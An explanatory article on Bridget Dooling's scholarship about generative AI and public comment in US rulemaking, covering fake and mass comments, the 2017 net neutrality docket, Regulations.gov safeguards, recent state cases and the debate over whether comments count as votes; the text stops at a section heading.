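# Bridget C. E. Dooling on generative AI and public comment in rulemaking

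## What a public comment is, and Dooling's work on the subject before ChatGPT

Bridget C. E. Dooling is a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University who studies how US federal agencies write regulations. According to her Ohio State University profile, she spent more than ten years as an attorney, senior policy analyst and deputy chief at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules. She then became a research professor at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center before moving to Ohio State. Much of her writing is about who drafts rules. She and Rachel Augustine Potter studied agencies that hire contractors to draft them, and her newest paper, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog (2026) published in September, is about agencies that use AI.

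In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Dooling and Mark Febrizio published *Robotic Rulemaking* with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. They argued that generative AI could help ordinary people write comments that agencies can use, but could also let bad actors produce false comments so varied and persuasive that agencies would stop trusting any comments. They thought agencies could avoid that outcome, mostly with the law and the shared systems they already had.

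The essay builds on a study that Dooling and six colleagues finished two years earlier. They concluded that fake and automated comments were a nuisance agencies could manage. Their reasons depend on what the law requires an agency to do with a comment.

### How notice-and-comment rulemaking works

Congress leaves much of the detail of its statutes to agencies, which fill it in with rules that have the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the usual procedure for making these rules, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking, with a number of exceptions.

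Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission wants to restrict a type of firework. It publishes a proposed rule and opens a docket, the public file of the rulemaking. Most agencies keep their dockets on Regulations.gov, a website that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. For a set period, often 30 or 60 days, anyone may submit a written comment, such as a manufacturer's injury figures, a trade association's legal objections or a parent's letter. Staff then sort and read the comments, check the claims that matter, and decide whether to change the proposal, drop it or go ahead. If the Commission goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. Anyone with legal standing can then challenge the rule in court.

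The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements, summarised the legal duties of an agency making a rule in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). The agency must let the public offer "data, views, or arguments", consider the "relevant matter presented", and state the rule's basis and purpose. The APA calls for only a "concise general statement", but courts require more. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". If the Commission ignored a well-founded objection to its injury figures, a court could set the fireworks rule aside. An agency must respond to a significant issue however many people raise it, which is one reason a tally of comments for and against does not bind the agency.

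Dooling and Febrizio observe that agencies can take months or years to finish a rule, partly because staff have to work out which of the information they receive is reliable.

The APA requires much less of the commenter. It opens the process to "interested persons", and agencies usually accept whatever text people send. ACUS noted in 2021 that the word "persons" might be a problem for comments written by software, but did not resolve the question. Dooling and Febrizio read the provision generously, as requiring the commenter to be a person but allowing that person to submit a comment no matter who or what drafted it.

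Agencies also take little interest in who the commenter is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed several agencies and found comments whose supposed senders said they had never sent them. GAO official Seto Bagdoyan said in an interview with the office that this "was not important for the agencies themselves", because they were looking for substance that might influence a rule. However, Regulations.gov carries a warning that knowingly making a materially false statement in a comment breaks federal law, though Dooling and Febrizio knew of nobody charged for doing so.

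### Mass, computer-generated and malattributed comments

In a mass comment campaign, an organisation gets many people to send an agency identical or nearly identical comments. An environmental group might write one paragraph against a pipeline rule and post it online for forty thousand members to sign and submit. Every sender is a real person who agrees with the comment. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the report Dooling and her colleagues wrote for ACUS, measures a mass response against the number of comments an agency normally receives, so thousands might count as a mass response where a few dozen would be typical.

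A computer-generated comment is one written by software, whoever submits it. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes a 2019 test in which a program wrote 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal before Weiss withdrew them.

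A malattributed comment carries the name of someone who does not exist or did not send it. The term comes from Michael Herz, a law professor and one of Dooling's co-authors, but ACUS prefers "falsely attributed". One person discovered a comment in their dead father's name supporting the repeal of federal internet rules.

Repetition, machine authorship and false names are separate properties, and a comment can have any combination of them. Ten thousand letters written by a program and signed with invented names have all three. A single letter that someone types and signs with a neighbour's name without permission is malattributed, even though no software wrote it.

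A computer-generated comment can also be honest. Dooling and Febrizio give the example of someone who supports a proposed fireworks rule because fireworks can traumatise small children and pets, and who asks ChatGPT to write a comment saying so to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If that person agrees with the result and sends it under their own name, the comment expresses their real opinion, even though ChatGPT wrote it.

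The 2021 report described software that removes the need for a human to write or submit the comment at all, and ACUS expected the information in such comments to be "limited or at least different". In the fireworks letter, by contrast, a human supplies the opinion and decides to send it. By 2023 the old category of "computer-generated" comments therefore covered two kinds that an agency might want to treat quite differently, and staff could not tell from the label which kind they had.

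### The net neutrality docket of 2017

Fake public comments caused wide concern five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to an investigation by the New York attorney general, Letitia James. Arbel (2021) reported her figures for the Associated Press in *New York Attorney General*.

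Opponents of net neutrality produced a little under half of the fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. In internal documents, the campaign described giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, companies that gather consumers' details for marketers, to recruit supporters with gift cards and similar prizes. Instead of recruiting anyone, the lead generators filed comments under real people's names without asking them. One copied its names from a data breach posted online.

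James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", though it criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices.

On the other side, a 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to file more than 7.7 million comments under fake names in support of net neutrality. Another 1.6 million or so supporting comments carried fake names, and many gave postal addresses outside the United States. The investigators never found out who sent them.

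Much of this was visible in the docket. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), the journal version of the study by Dooling and her colleagues, reports that only about six per cent of the comments were unique and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. A consulting firm traced roughly a third of the comments to temporary or disposable email domains.

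The article, also citing the attorney general, counts 9.3 million malattributed comments, about half the figure in the press. The lower figure is exactly the sum of the student's 7.7 million and the 1.6 million of unknown origin, so it apparently leaves out the comments that the lead generators filed. Those comments are also malattributed by Herz's definition, since the people named on them had not sent them.

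People could produce millions of comments without a language model, using only stock text, lists of names and a script. The stock text also made the comments easy to group.

### The study for ACUS

ACUS commissioned its study from Steven Balla, Reeve Bull, Dooling, Emily Hammond, Herz, Michael Livermore and Beth Simone Noveck. They delivered the final report at the start of June 2021, a few weeks after James published her findings, and the article followed in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2022.

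Their evidence came mainly from interviews in the summer and autumn of 2020. They spoke to rulemaking staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Transportation and the FCC, and to the GSA officials responsible for the government's docket system. A technical advisory group from government, industry and universities commented on the work, as did a round table of agency officials. The authors say they did not choose the interviewees as a representative or random sample.

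Balla and colleagues concluded that mass, computer-generated and malattributed comments did not amount to "a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They wrote that nobody had found the comments to violate federal law and that, in general, the comments did not undermine the integrity of the process. They also knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm, either in particular rulemakings or across the system. But they acknowledged that such comments can bury useful information, use up staff time and damage public confidence in a rule, and that malattributed ones can hurt the people whose names they carry.

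They were calm mainly because of how agencies read comments. Staff look for facts and arguments that they can check, so a million false signatures under a bare "I oppose this rule" could hardly mislead them. Dooling and Febrizio later summarised the finding by saying that the risk of a malattributed comment misleading an agency was lower than one might expect, because of the way agencies evaluate comments. Bull, then ACUS's research director, applied the same reasoning to fraudulent comments that contain relevant facts an agency can verify, telling Federal News Network that the agency should in theory take those facts into account, whoever signed the comment.

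As ACUS acknowledged, that reasoning has a gap, because the commenter's name is sometimes part of the evidence. A nurse's comment about how a rule would work on a hospital ward has value because a nurse wrote it, so a false name there can deceive an agency in a way it cannot on a comment that only repeats a slogan.

The finding also relies heavily on what agency staff said about themselves. Harold Feld made this point in a 2021 ProMarket critique of the preliminary report and the draft recommendation. Feld is a senior vice president of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the net neutrality repeal and took part in the ACUS proceeding. He wrote that officials no doubt sincerely believe that mass comments do not sway them, just as doctors believe that gifts from drug companies do not affect what they prescribe. The comparison is fair, because an official whom a false comment had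 misled would be poorly placed to report it in an interview. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. But Feld had no example of a rule that fake comments had changed, and the $4.2 million shows only that the industry group thought volume was worth buying, not that it worked.

Feld also complained that the draft put real citizens and identity thieves in one category. According to Feld, the draft even used the supposed harmlessness of fake comments to doubt whether forging one is a crime, since the federal statutes cover only false statements that are material to a decision. Feld's own categories are a little loose, since the critique counts form letters that people send by clicking a button as "computer-generated". Under the ACUS definition those are mass comments, because a human wrote the words. But the worry about lumping was reasonable, and the text that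 ACUS adopted partly addresses it. It says that ACUS, in covering the three types in one document, "does not mean to suggest" that agencies should treat them alike. It also says that widespread participation is not itself a problem.

The words "at this time" also matter because the interviews took place two years before ChatGPT. In 2023, Dooling and Febrizio argued that generative AI disturbs the equilibrium the study had described.

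ACUS adopted its recommendation on 17 June 2021. It is not binding, and most of it is practical advice about handling files. ACUS asked GSA to provide a common de-duplication tool, which would group identical or nearly identical comments so that staff need not read each copy. Campaign organisers could send one comment with many signatures. An agency could post one example of a repeated letter, provided its reported total still counted every copy.

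ACUS advised agencies to flag or separate the computer-generated comments they identify, where feasible, and to use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting. An agency that knowingly relies on a computer-generated comment should say so in the final rule. ACUS also recommended that people who find their names on comments they never sent be able to ask the agency to remove or anonymise those comments, even after the deadline. If the agency wants to rely on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed, it should keep an anonymised version in the docket.

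Much of this depends on whether staff can spot the comment, and ACUS conceded that telling software's writing from a person's was already a problem in 2021. It also declined to say how much any of these comments should count in an agency's decision, or whether the number of comments on each side should matter.

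## How AI-written comments could flood or mislead an agency

In their Brookings essay, Dooling and Febrizio discuss three ways ChatGPT and similar tools could damage the comment process. A flood of submissions could crash the website that receives them. Even if the site stays up, the comments could be too numerous and varied for staff to get through. Comments containing invented evidence could also persuade an agency to write a worse rule. They thought the website was fairly safe and worried more about the people reading the comments.

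### Overwhelming the website

A 2019 test by Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed how exposed an unprotected site could be. Weiss's program sent 1,001 machine-written comments to Medicaid.gov, which was taking comments on a proposed waiver for Idaho. According to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?*, most of them opposed the waiver, but some supported it or took no side, which made the set look more natural. The site blocked one of the internet addresses the program used, but the others kept working. Weiss recommended that agencies add a CAPTCHA, a test that tries to tell people from software.

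Regulations.gov already had defences against automated comments. Febrizio described them in January 2023, three months before the Brookings essay, in his own commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* People using the web form had to pass Google's reCAPTCHA, the checkbox and picture puzzle. Organisations could instead send comments in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system submit material directly to another. They needed an access key from GSA, and each could hold at most two. A key allowed 50 submissions a minute and 500 an hour, so anyone sending at full speed would reach the hourly limit in ten minutes. GSA could also cancel the key of a user who abused it.

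Dooling and Febrizio relied on the same safeguards in April, calling them "not foolproof" but meaningful. However, the limits protect the servers more than the staff. Someone with a single key could submit 500 comments an hour without exceeding the limit, which adds up to 12,000 a day, or 360,000 over a 30-day comment period.

Febrizio's argument was also limited to Regulations.gov. He warned that states, and federal agencies with their own comment systems, might be more vulnerable. The FCC was using its own system when it received the fake net neutrality comments in 2017. Participants at a November 2023 event said the FCC had been reluctant to use a CAPTCHA and had read the law as requiring it to accept even apparent spam. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of the event, *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* (2024), reports that Regulations.gov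 had not had the same trouble since 2017.

In August 2025, GSA closed the bulk channel to everyone except federal agencies with approved uses, according to an email quoted in 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment*. GSA's guide for software developers still listed the keys and both limits a year later, but the limits now apply only to the approved agencies. The closure also affects honest campaigns. The advocacy software EveryAction adapted by having supporters copy a prepared text, follow a link to Regulations.gov and paste it in themselves, according to Frontanes (2026), *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*.

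For the public, that leaves the CAPTCHA on the web form, which the site was still using in November 2024, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). It probably still deters casual abuse. But software has become much better at passing such tests since 2023, and no CAPTCHA can show whether the person submitting a comment wrote it or gave their real name. Febrizio conceded that a sufficiently motivated group could probably get around the safeguards.

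Until September 2026, people could also fake a flood of comments on Regulations.gov without AI, by overstating how many people a comment represented. The form asked anyone who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and the site added whatever number they typed to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. GSA has since removed the question but has not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated that figure, but they could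 think of no other explanation.

Even 164,000 comments is exceptional. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that dockets rarely reach six figures, and few of the comments in the largest ones contain information that could improve a rule.

### Overwhelming the staff

Agencies cope with mass comment campaigns with de-duplication software, which groups comments by wording. The White House cited an agency that used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At two minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours instead of 10,000.

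Generative AI weakens the method because it can word one argument in thousands of ways. A campaign that once sent 100,000 copies of a letter could send 100,000 different letters, and the software might treat most of them as new. Staff could not safely skip them, because the agency has to respond to significant points and any of the letters might raise one. Dooling and Febrizio noted that this could appeal to advocates who only want to slow a rule down.

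For his January commentary, Febrizio asked ChatGPT to write a comment of up to 250 words opposing a Department of Labor proposal on when a worker counts as an independent contractor, and then one supporting it. Both were fluent and well organized. Febrizio, who had read hundreds of public comments for an earlier study, judged them comparable to the letters in a mass comment campaign.

The objection was much weaker on substance. Its complaint was that the proposal would make it easier for companies to treat workers as contractors, but the Department wanted to replace a 2021 rule that was friendlier to contractor status. A specialist would have spotted the mistake at once, but a member of the public could easily have signed the letter without noticing it.

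Two comments were too few to show whether a large batch would escape the grouping software, and Febrizio called that an open question. He asked ChatGPT, which replied that it could write an almost limitless number of distinct comments. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is poor evidence, but Weiss had already generated more than a thousand distinct comments with a far weaker model.

Reading more carefully would not have helped much either. In a survey, Weiss asked 108 people who had all passed a test on recognising machine-written text to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 26 comments. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019).

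People acting in good faith could also create the extra work. Dooling and Febrizio wrote that a large number of authentic, substantive and varied comments gave them "some pause", because such comments could overwhelm staff without breaking any rule. They suggested that agencies use language models to group comments by content instead of wording, which could recover some of the time. But they disliked the prospect of an arms race in which both sides spend more on technology and the agency learns nothing new about its rule.

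### Misleading the agency

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a confident technical paragraph about a study that does not exist. Someone who wants to block the fireworks rule could ask it for a comment that cites invented injury data. An honest person could also send false information without realising it. Dooling and Febrizio mention that when Steven Balla, who co-wrote the ACUS study, asked ChatGPT for his biography, it placed him at the wrong university and credited him with a book he had not written.

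The ACUS study's reassurance applied mainly to fake comments that only supported or opposed a rule, whereas an invented table of injuries looks like the evidence that agencies want. People could always send an agency false data, but a convincing fake took some expertise and effort to write before generative AI made it easy.

Dooling and Febrizio borrow the idea of a pooling equilibrium from game theory to describe where this could lead. Economists often apply it to insurance. An insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones has to offer them all the same terms, so the careful ones pay for the accidents of the reckless. Similarly, an agency that cannot tell genuine comments from malicious ones may start to assume that any comment could be fake and give all of them less weight. The public would then lose a way to improve the rules it has to live under.

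To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agency receives 100 comments that offer evidence, of which 95 are genuine and 5 are fabricated. Staff need two hours to check each one, or 200 hours in all. If someone uses AI to add another 100 fabrications, the genuine share falls from 95% to 47.5% and checking takes 400 hours. An official who trusted a comment without checking it would nearly always have been right before, but would now be wrong slightly more often than right. The genuine comments are the same as before, but they are much less useful to an official who has no time to check them.

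If two hours of checking exposes a fabrication, the agency can still find all 95 genuine comments, but with twice the work. Real pooling begins when the checks stop working or the agency no longer has the resources to do them. Some commenters could also make their comments more credible. A fireworks manufacturer can attach its raw data and name an engineer who will answer questions, whereas a parent describing a child's panic on the Fourth of July has little more than the story. General distrust would therefore probably hurt ordinary people more than companies and trade associations.

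Dooling and Febrizio did not think this outcome was inevitable. The APA does not let an agency dismiss all public comments because some may be fake. In their experience, agency staff work hard to verify what commenters tell them, and if that fails, the courts can review the rule. Agencies have also worked together on new problems before, including mass comment campaigns, through the shared programme behind Regulations.gov.

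An agency that announced it would ignore its comments would almost certainly lose in court. But a court reviewing the final rule would see only the agency's written responses, so it wouldn't know if a tired official had skimmed the four-hundredth technical comment. The law therefore protects a significant objection that somebody brings to the judge's attention better than a useful detail that nobody at the agency noticed.

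### Help for people who could not otherwise write a usable comment

Generative AI makes it easier to write honest comments as well as fabricated ones. The comments that influence agencies tend to follow a professional format and contain technical information, which suits organisations that can pay lawyers and economists. When a rule costs a million people a little each and benefits one industry a great deal, few of them have much reason to learn how commenting works. Dooling and Febrizio thought generative AI could help such people organise what they know into comments an agency can use.

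How much generative AI helps a commenter depends on what the person tells it. Someone who asks only for a letter supporting the fireworks rule is likely to get something close to a form letter, but someone who also describes what happened to their dog, when, and with which product gives the agency a fact it may not have had. Dooling and Febrizio observed that personal stories sometimes reveal problems an agency had not anticipated, though they wondered whether AI would bring out real experiences or fake them. The White House also recognised in 2024 that generative AI can help commenters, giving the example of a newcomer to the regulatory process who uses it to draft a comment.

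### The Southern California and Washington State cases

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift homes from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while items on its agenda usually attract a handful of comments.

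A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

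To verify the emails, district staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had drafted. Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but five replies are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was false, and the district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

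AI's role is even less certain. The headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers them to clients. CiviClick also denies sending any email without the sender's consent.

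People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible given the two-vote margin, but the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

The Washington State case concerned a bill to tax incomes above $1 million. Before a legislative hearing in the state, anyone can go online and sign in as "pro" or "con" without testifying. KUOW reported in *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) that more than 100,000 names appeared against the bill in the House in February 2026, and fewer than 10,000 in favour or neutral. The "con" list included the name of Victoria Hunt, a state senator who was sponsoring the bill.

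The reported figure of about 37,000 suspect submissions comes from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax. Its *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* gives 15,573 duplicate sign-ins for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing. The group accepted that some of these might belong to different people with the same name. Its firmer evidence was a list of more than 100 people who had confirmed that someone used their names without permission. April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House Finance Committee, spoke of "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026). The House clerk opened an investigation.

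Without the 22,251 duplicates, the House list would still have had more than 77,000 names against the tax. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the sign-in records, found suspicious patterns on both sides and concluded that removing them still left a large majority against the bill. The governor nevertheless signed it on 30 March. Opponents have since filed 511,000 signatures to repeal it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Opponents file 511K signatures to repeal WA millionaire tax*, so much of the opposition was evidently real.

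Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, reported that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. However, Invest in Washington Now did not mention AI, and signing in "con" requires no written comment. A simple script or a group of people with a list of names could have done the same. The page had a CAPTCHA, according to GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition*, but it did not prevent the impersonations.

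Both cases arose outside federal rulemaking, one before a regional board and the other before a state legislature. Members of both bodies may reasonably care how many people object. The suspicion in both cases was that someone had used other people's names to exaggerate the opposition. That is the old problem of malattributed comments, and neither case involved the invented expert evidence that Dooling and Febrizio feared.

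### A check of two federal dockets

The Technology Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran every comment from two recent FCC proceedings, one about telephone networks and one about satellites, through a commercial AI detector called Pangram. Its post *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that, of the 144 filings, the detector classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found traces of AI in the other 11. The post discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote it.

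One of the mixed filings came from the satellite company Embratel. The detector found almost no AI-written text in the opening sections, which set out the company's position on foreign ownership and licensing deadlines, but much more in the later, routine sections. The institute suggested that lawyers had written the core of the filing and used AI for the rest, much as they might reuse text from an earlier case.

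The result is evidence that AI-written comments have not yet taken over ordinary technical dockets. We can learn little from it about a flood of comments, because most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither proceeding had attracted a mass campaign. The institute acknowledged this, and also that two dockets are a small sample and that detectors make mistakes. The detector also looks for machine-written prose, not false statements, so the two filings it flagged may contain no false statements, and it would not have flagged an invented study written by a person.

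## Comment as information and not as a vote

Dooling and Febrizio were more troubled by invented evidence than by invented opposition because they see a comment as information, not as a vote. Most administrative lawyers and agency officials share this view. The Brookings essay uses it to explain, in a few sentences, why most observers dismiss mass comment campaigns.

### The argument and the law behind it

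Dooling and Febrizio write that the laws governing regulatory decisions generally neither call for agencies to consider public opinion nor allow it, and that agencies look to comments for substantive and technical information. The number of comments would be a poor guide to public opinion anyway, they add, because commenters are not a representative sample. Some commenters may not be real people, and generative AI makes that more likely. An agency that receives 50,000 objections therefore learns little from the total about whether its rule is good, or even about how many people dislike it.

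The argument depends mainly on its legal premise. Where a statute rules out public opinion, an agency could not use even a perfect measure of it. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, the Fish and Wildlife Service must decide whether to list a species "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". The agency received about 670,000 comments on whether to list the polar bear as threatened, but the number of people who want to protect polar bears has no bearing on whether the species is in danger.

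The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal rules, has rejected the idea that commenters can outvote an agency. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), it wrote that rulemaking is not a process in which "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". In *U.S. Cellular v. FCC* (2001), it held that the FCC did not have to take the approach that most commenters favoured. Under the court's earlier decision in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if true, would require a change to the proposed rule. A bare statement of opposition does not meet that test, however many people submit it.

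The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) goes further than these decisions, stating that an agency may not base a final rule on the number of comments for or against it. The court held only that an agency need not follow the majority, which leaves open whether it may give the majority's view some weight. The Department of Agriculture openly gave it weight in 2000, when it barred irradiated food from carrying the organic label and explained that the ban was "based solely on consumer preference", as shown by the overwhelming public comment. Consumer preference was relevant because an organic label is only useful if it means what shoppers think it means. Dooling and Febrizio's "generally" is therefore an important qualification.

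The first Trump administration tried to give comment totals legal force in a different way. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to say so clearly if it wants an agency to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The administration argued that the 4.3 million comments on the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era climate rule, were evidence of such significance. Natasha Brunstein and Richard Revesz criticised this argument in *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), pointing out that the same administration had defended its net neutrality rule, which drew almost six times as many comments, and that the Supreme Court had never used a comment count in this way. If the Court did, opponents could help defeat a rule by flooding the docket with comments in its favour, since only the total would matter.

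### Three versions of a fireworks docket

Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposes to ban a type of firework that sometimes tips over and fires sideways. Ten thousand people write "I oppose this rule" without giving a reason. One manufacturer sends the results of 500 test firings in which a wider base stopped the tipping. Staff can check the data and repeat the tests. If the results hold up, the Commission has to allow the wider base or explain why it will not. The 10,000 objections contain nothing to check, so the Commission could probably respond to them with a sentence acknowledging them.

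Now suppose someone uses AI to add another 10,000 objections, each worded differently but still without any facts. This would double the opposition if comments were votes. But the agency is looking for information, so the case against the rule is only as strong as before, and there is little to gain from adding the comments. Staff do have more text to sort through before they can be sure that the new comments add nothing.

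Under the same view, the Commission ignores the total number of comments, which protects it from fake opposition but not from fake data. A dishonest commenter therefore has a reason to forge evidence instead, such as a report of 500 test firings that never took place.

In a third version, the number of comments is itself evidence. The Commission also wants seasonal sellers to keep their stock in steel cabinets, and it estimates that 800 sellers would have to buy one. Five thousand sellers send nearly identical comments saying that they would need a cabinet, at about $2,000 each. An official who read only one comment would learn the price but not how many sellers say they need a cabinet. If the comments are genuine and come from different sellers, the rule would cost at least $10 million, not the $1.6 million that the Commission's estimate implies.

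The 5,000 comments do not show what share of all sellers would need a cabinet, because sellers who already own one had less reason to write. The comments are also easy to fake, so the Commission would have to check a sample of the names against business records before changing its estimate. Dooling and Febrizio do not discuss a case like this, but it is consistent with their argument. The number matters as evidence of a cost the Commission has to consider, not as a count of people against the rule.

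Real campaigns rarely ask people to describe their own experience. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, a podcast discussion among several of Dooling's co-authors on the ACUS study, Steven Balla said some campaigns do ask for this, from small farmers or dry cleaners for example. He thought agencies would give such accounts more than a brief look. But organisers know that far fewer members will take part if they have to write something themselves.

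### Mendelson's case for mass comments

Dooling and Febrizio name Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, as a notable exception to the general dismissal of mass comments. In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011), she argued that agencies make value judgements as well as technical ones. Scientists can estimate how many cancers a limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but they cannot tell an agency how much risk people should have to accept. Congress often leaves that choice to unelected officials. Elections give those officials little guidance, because few people choose a president over an issue as specific as infant bath seats. Comments at least address the agency's actual proposal, and the APA lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments.

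Mendelson's examples suggest that agencies often ignore such views. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague Island National Seashore. Of about 7,600 comments, 7,264 supported a complete ban there and about 170 supported the proposal. In the final rule, the Park Service discussed safety, crowding and other technical issues, but according to Mendelson it never engaged with the preference for a ban.

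Mendelson does not want agencies to count comments as votes, and agrees with the courts that agencies need not follow the majority. She proposes that agencies look more closely when comments are especially numerous, lean strongly one way, raise something the statute allows the agency to consider, are coherent and persuasive, and conflict with the agency's plan. The agency could then commission a poll, hold focus groups, convene a randomly chosen civil jury or take the question to senior officials.

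In a similar case in 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was deciding who could have a switch fitted to turn off a car's airbags. Nearly all of the roughly 600 members of the public who commented wanted the switch to be available to anyone. The agency thought they had misjudged the danger, so it held focus groups and learned from them that better information would help. It then allowed switches only in limited circumstances, but it took the commenters' fears seriously and ran a public information campaign.

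Mendelson also defends the form letter, because people put their names to it and are unlikely to press "send" unless they broadly agree with the text. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), Mendelson noted that companies pay professionals to draft their comments too. Mendelson also argued there that commenting serves democracy by giving people a say on a particular rule between elections, bringing in groups that industry would otherwise drown out, and showing elected politicians what some of their constituents think. Mendelson warned in 2011 that if agencies disregard these comments, people may stop taking part and become less willing to accept the result. Agencies would also have more reason to present value judgements as science.

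### Replies, and other ways to learn what people think

The main objection to using comments as a measure of public values is that commenters choose themselves. Reeve Bull said on the podcast that an organisation might get 60,000 members to write in, which would show what those members think but not what the country thinks. People with strong views are also more likely to write than people in the middle. Collecting more comments does not solve this, because the views of even a million volunteers could differ from the public's by an unknown amount, whereas a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

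Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, therefore suggested randomised polls as a better guide. Mendelson replied that polls reach far fewer people, that some of those people do not respond, and that a poll about one proposed rule takes time to design. The objection about time is reasonable, but the one about size is weak, since a small random sample usually measures opinion better than a huge self-selected one. On the podcast, Michael Livermore made a stronger case for comments. He argued that voters are self-selected too, and that a democracy may want to hear from people who care enough to act. That is a good reason to listen to commenters, but not to treat their number as an estimate of public opinion.

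Bull has proposed citizen juries, in which a demographically representative group considers an issue and advises the agency. These juries would reflect public opinion more accurately than a docket does, but Bull expected them to suit only a few rules, and Livermore pointed out that very few people could take part in each jury.

AI makes Mendelson's test easier to game. Software can now produce a large number of coherent, persuasive comments that lean heavily one way. Mendelson wrote in 2021 that agencies must filter out false and bot comments. *Should Mass Comments Count?* (Mendelson 2013) proposed reforms that would have stopped one person from filing several identical comments and made groups disclose that they sponsor a commenting website. A limit on identical comments does little against a program that words each comment differently. But a fake campaign that passed Mendelson's test would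 lead only to further investigation, and a good poll would probably show that the public did not share the campaign's view. The agency would lose time and money but would not necessarily write a worse rule.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both reject treating public comment as a vote. Dooling and Febrizio's position is convincing in the polar bear case, where the statute makes the question scientific. It is less convincing in the jet ski case, because test data can show how loud jet skis are but not whether a quiet beach matters more than the freedom to ride one.

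### What commenters think they are doing

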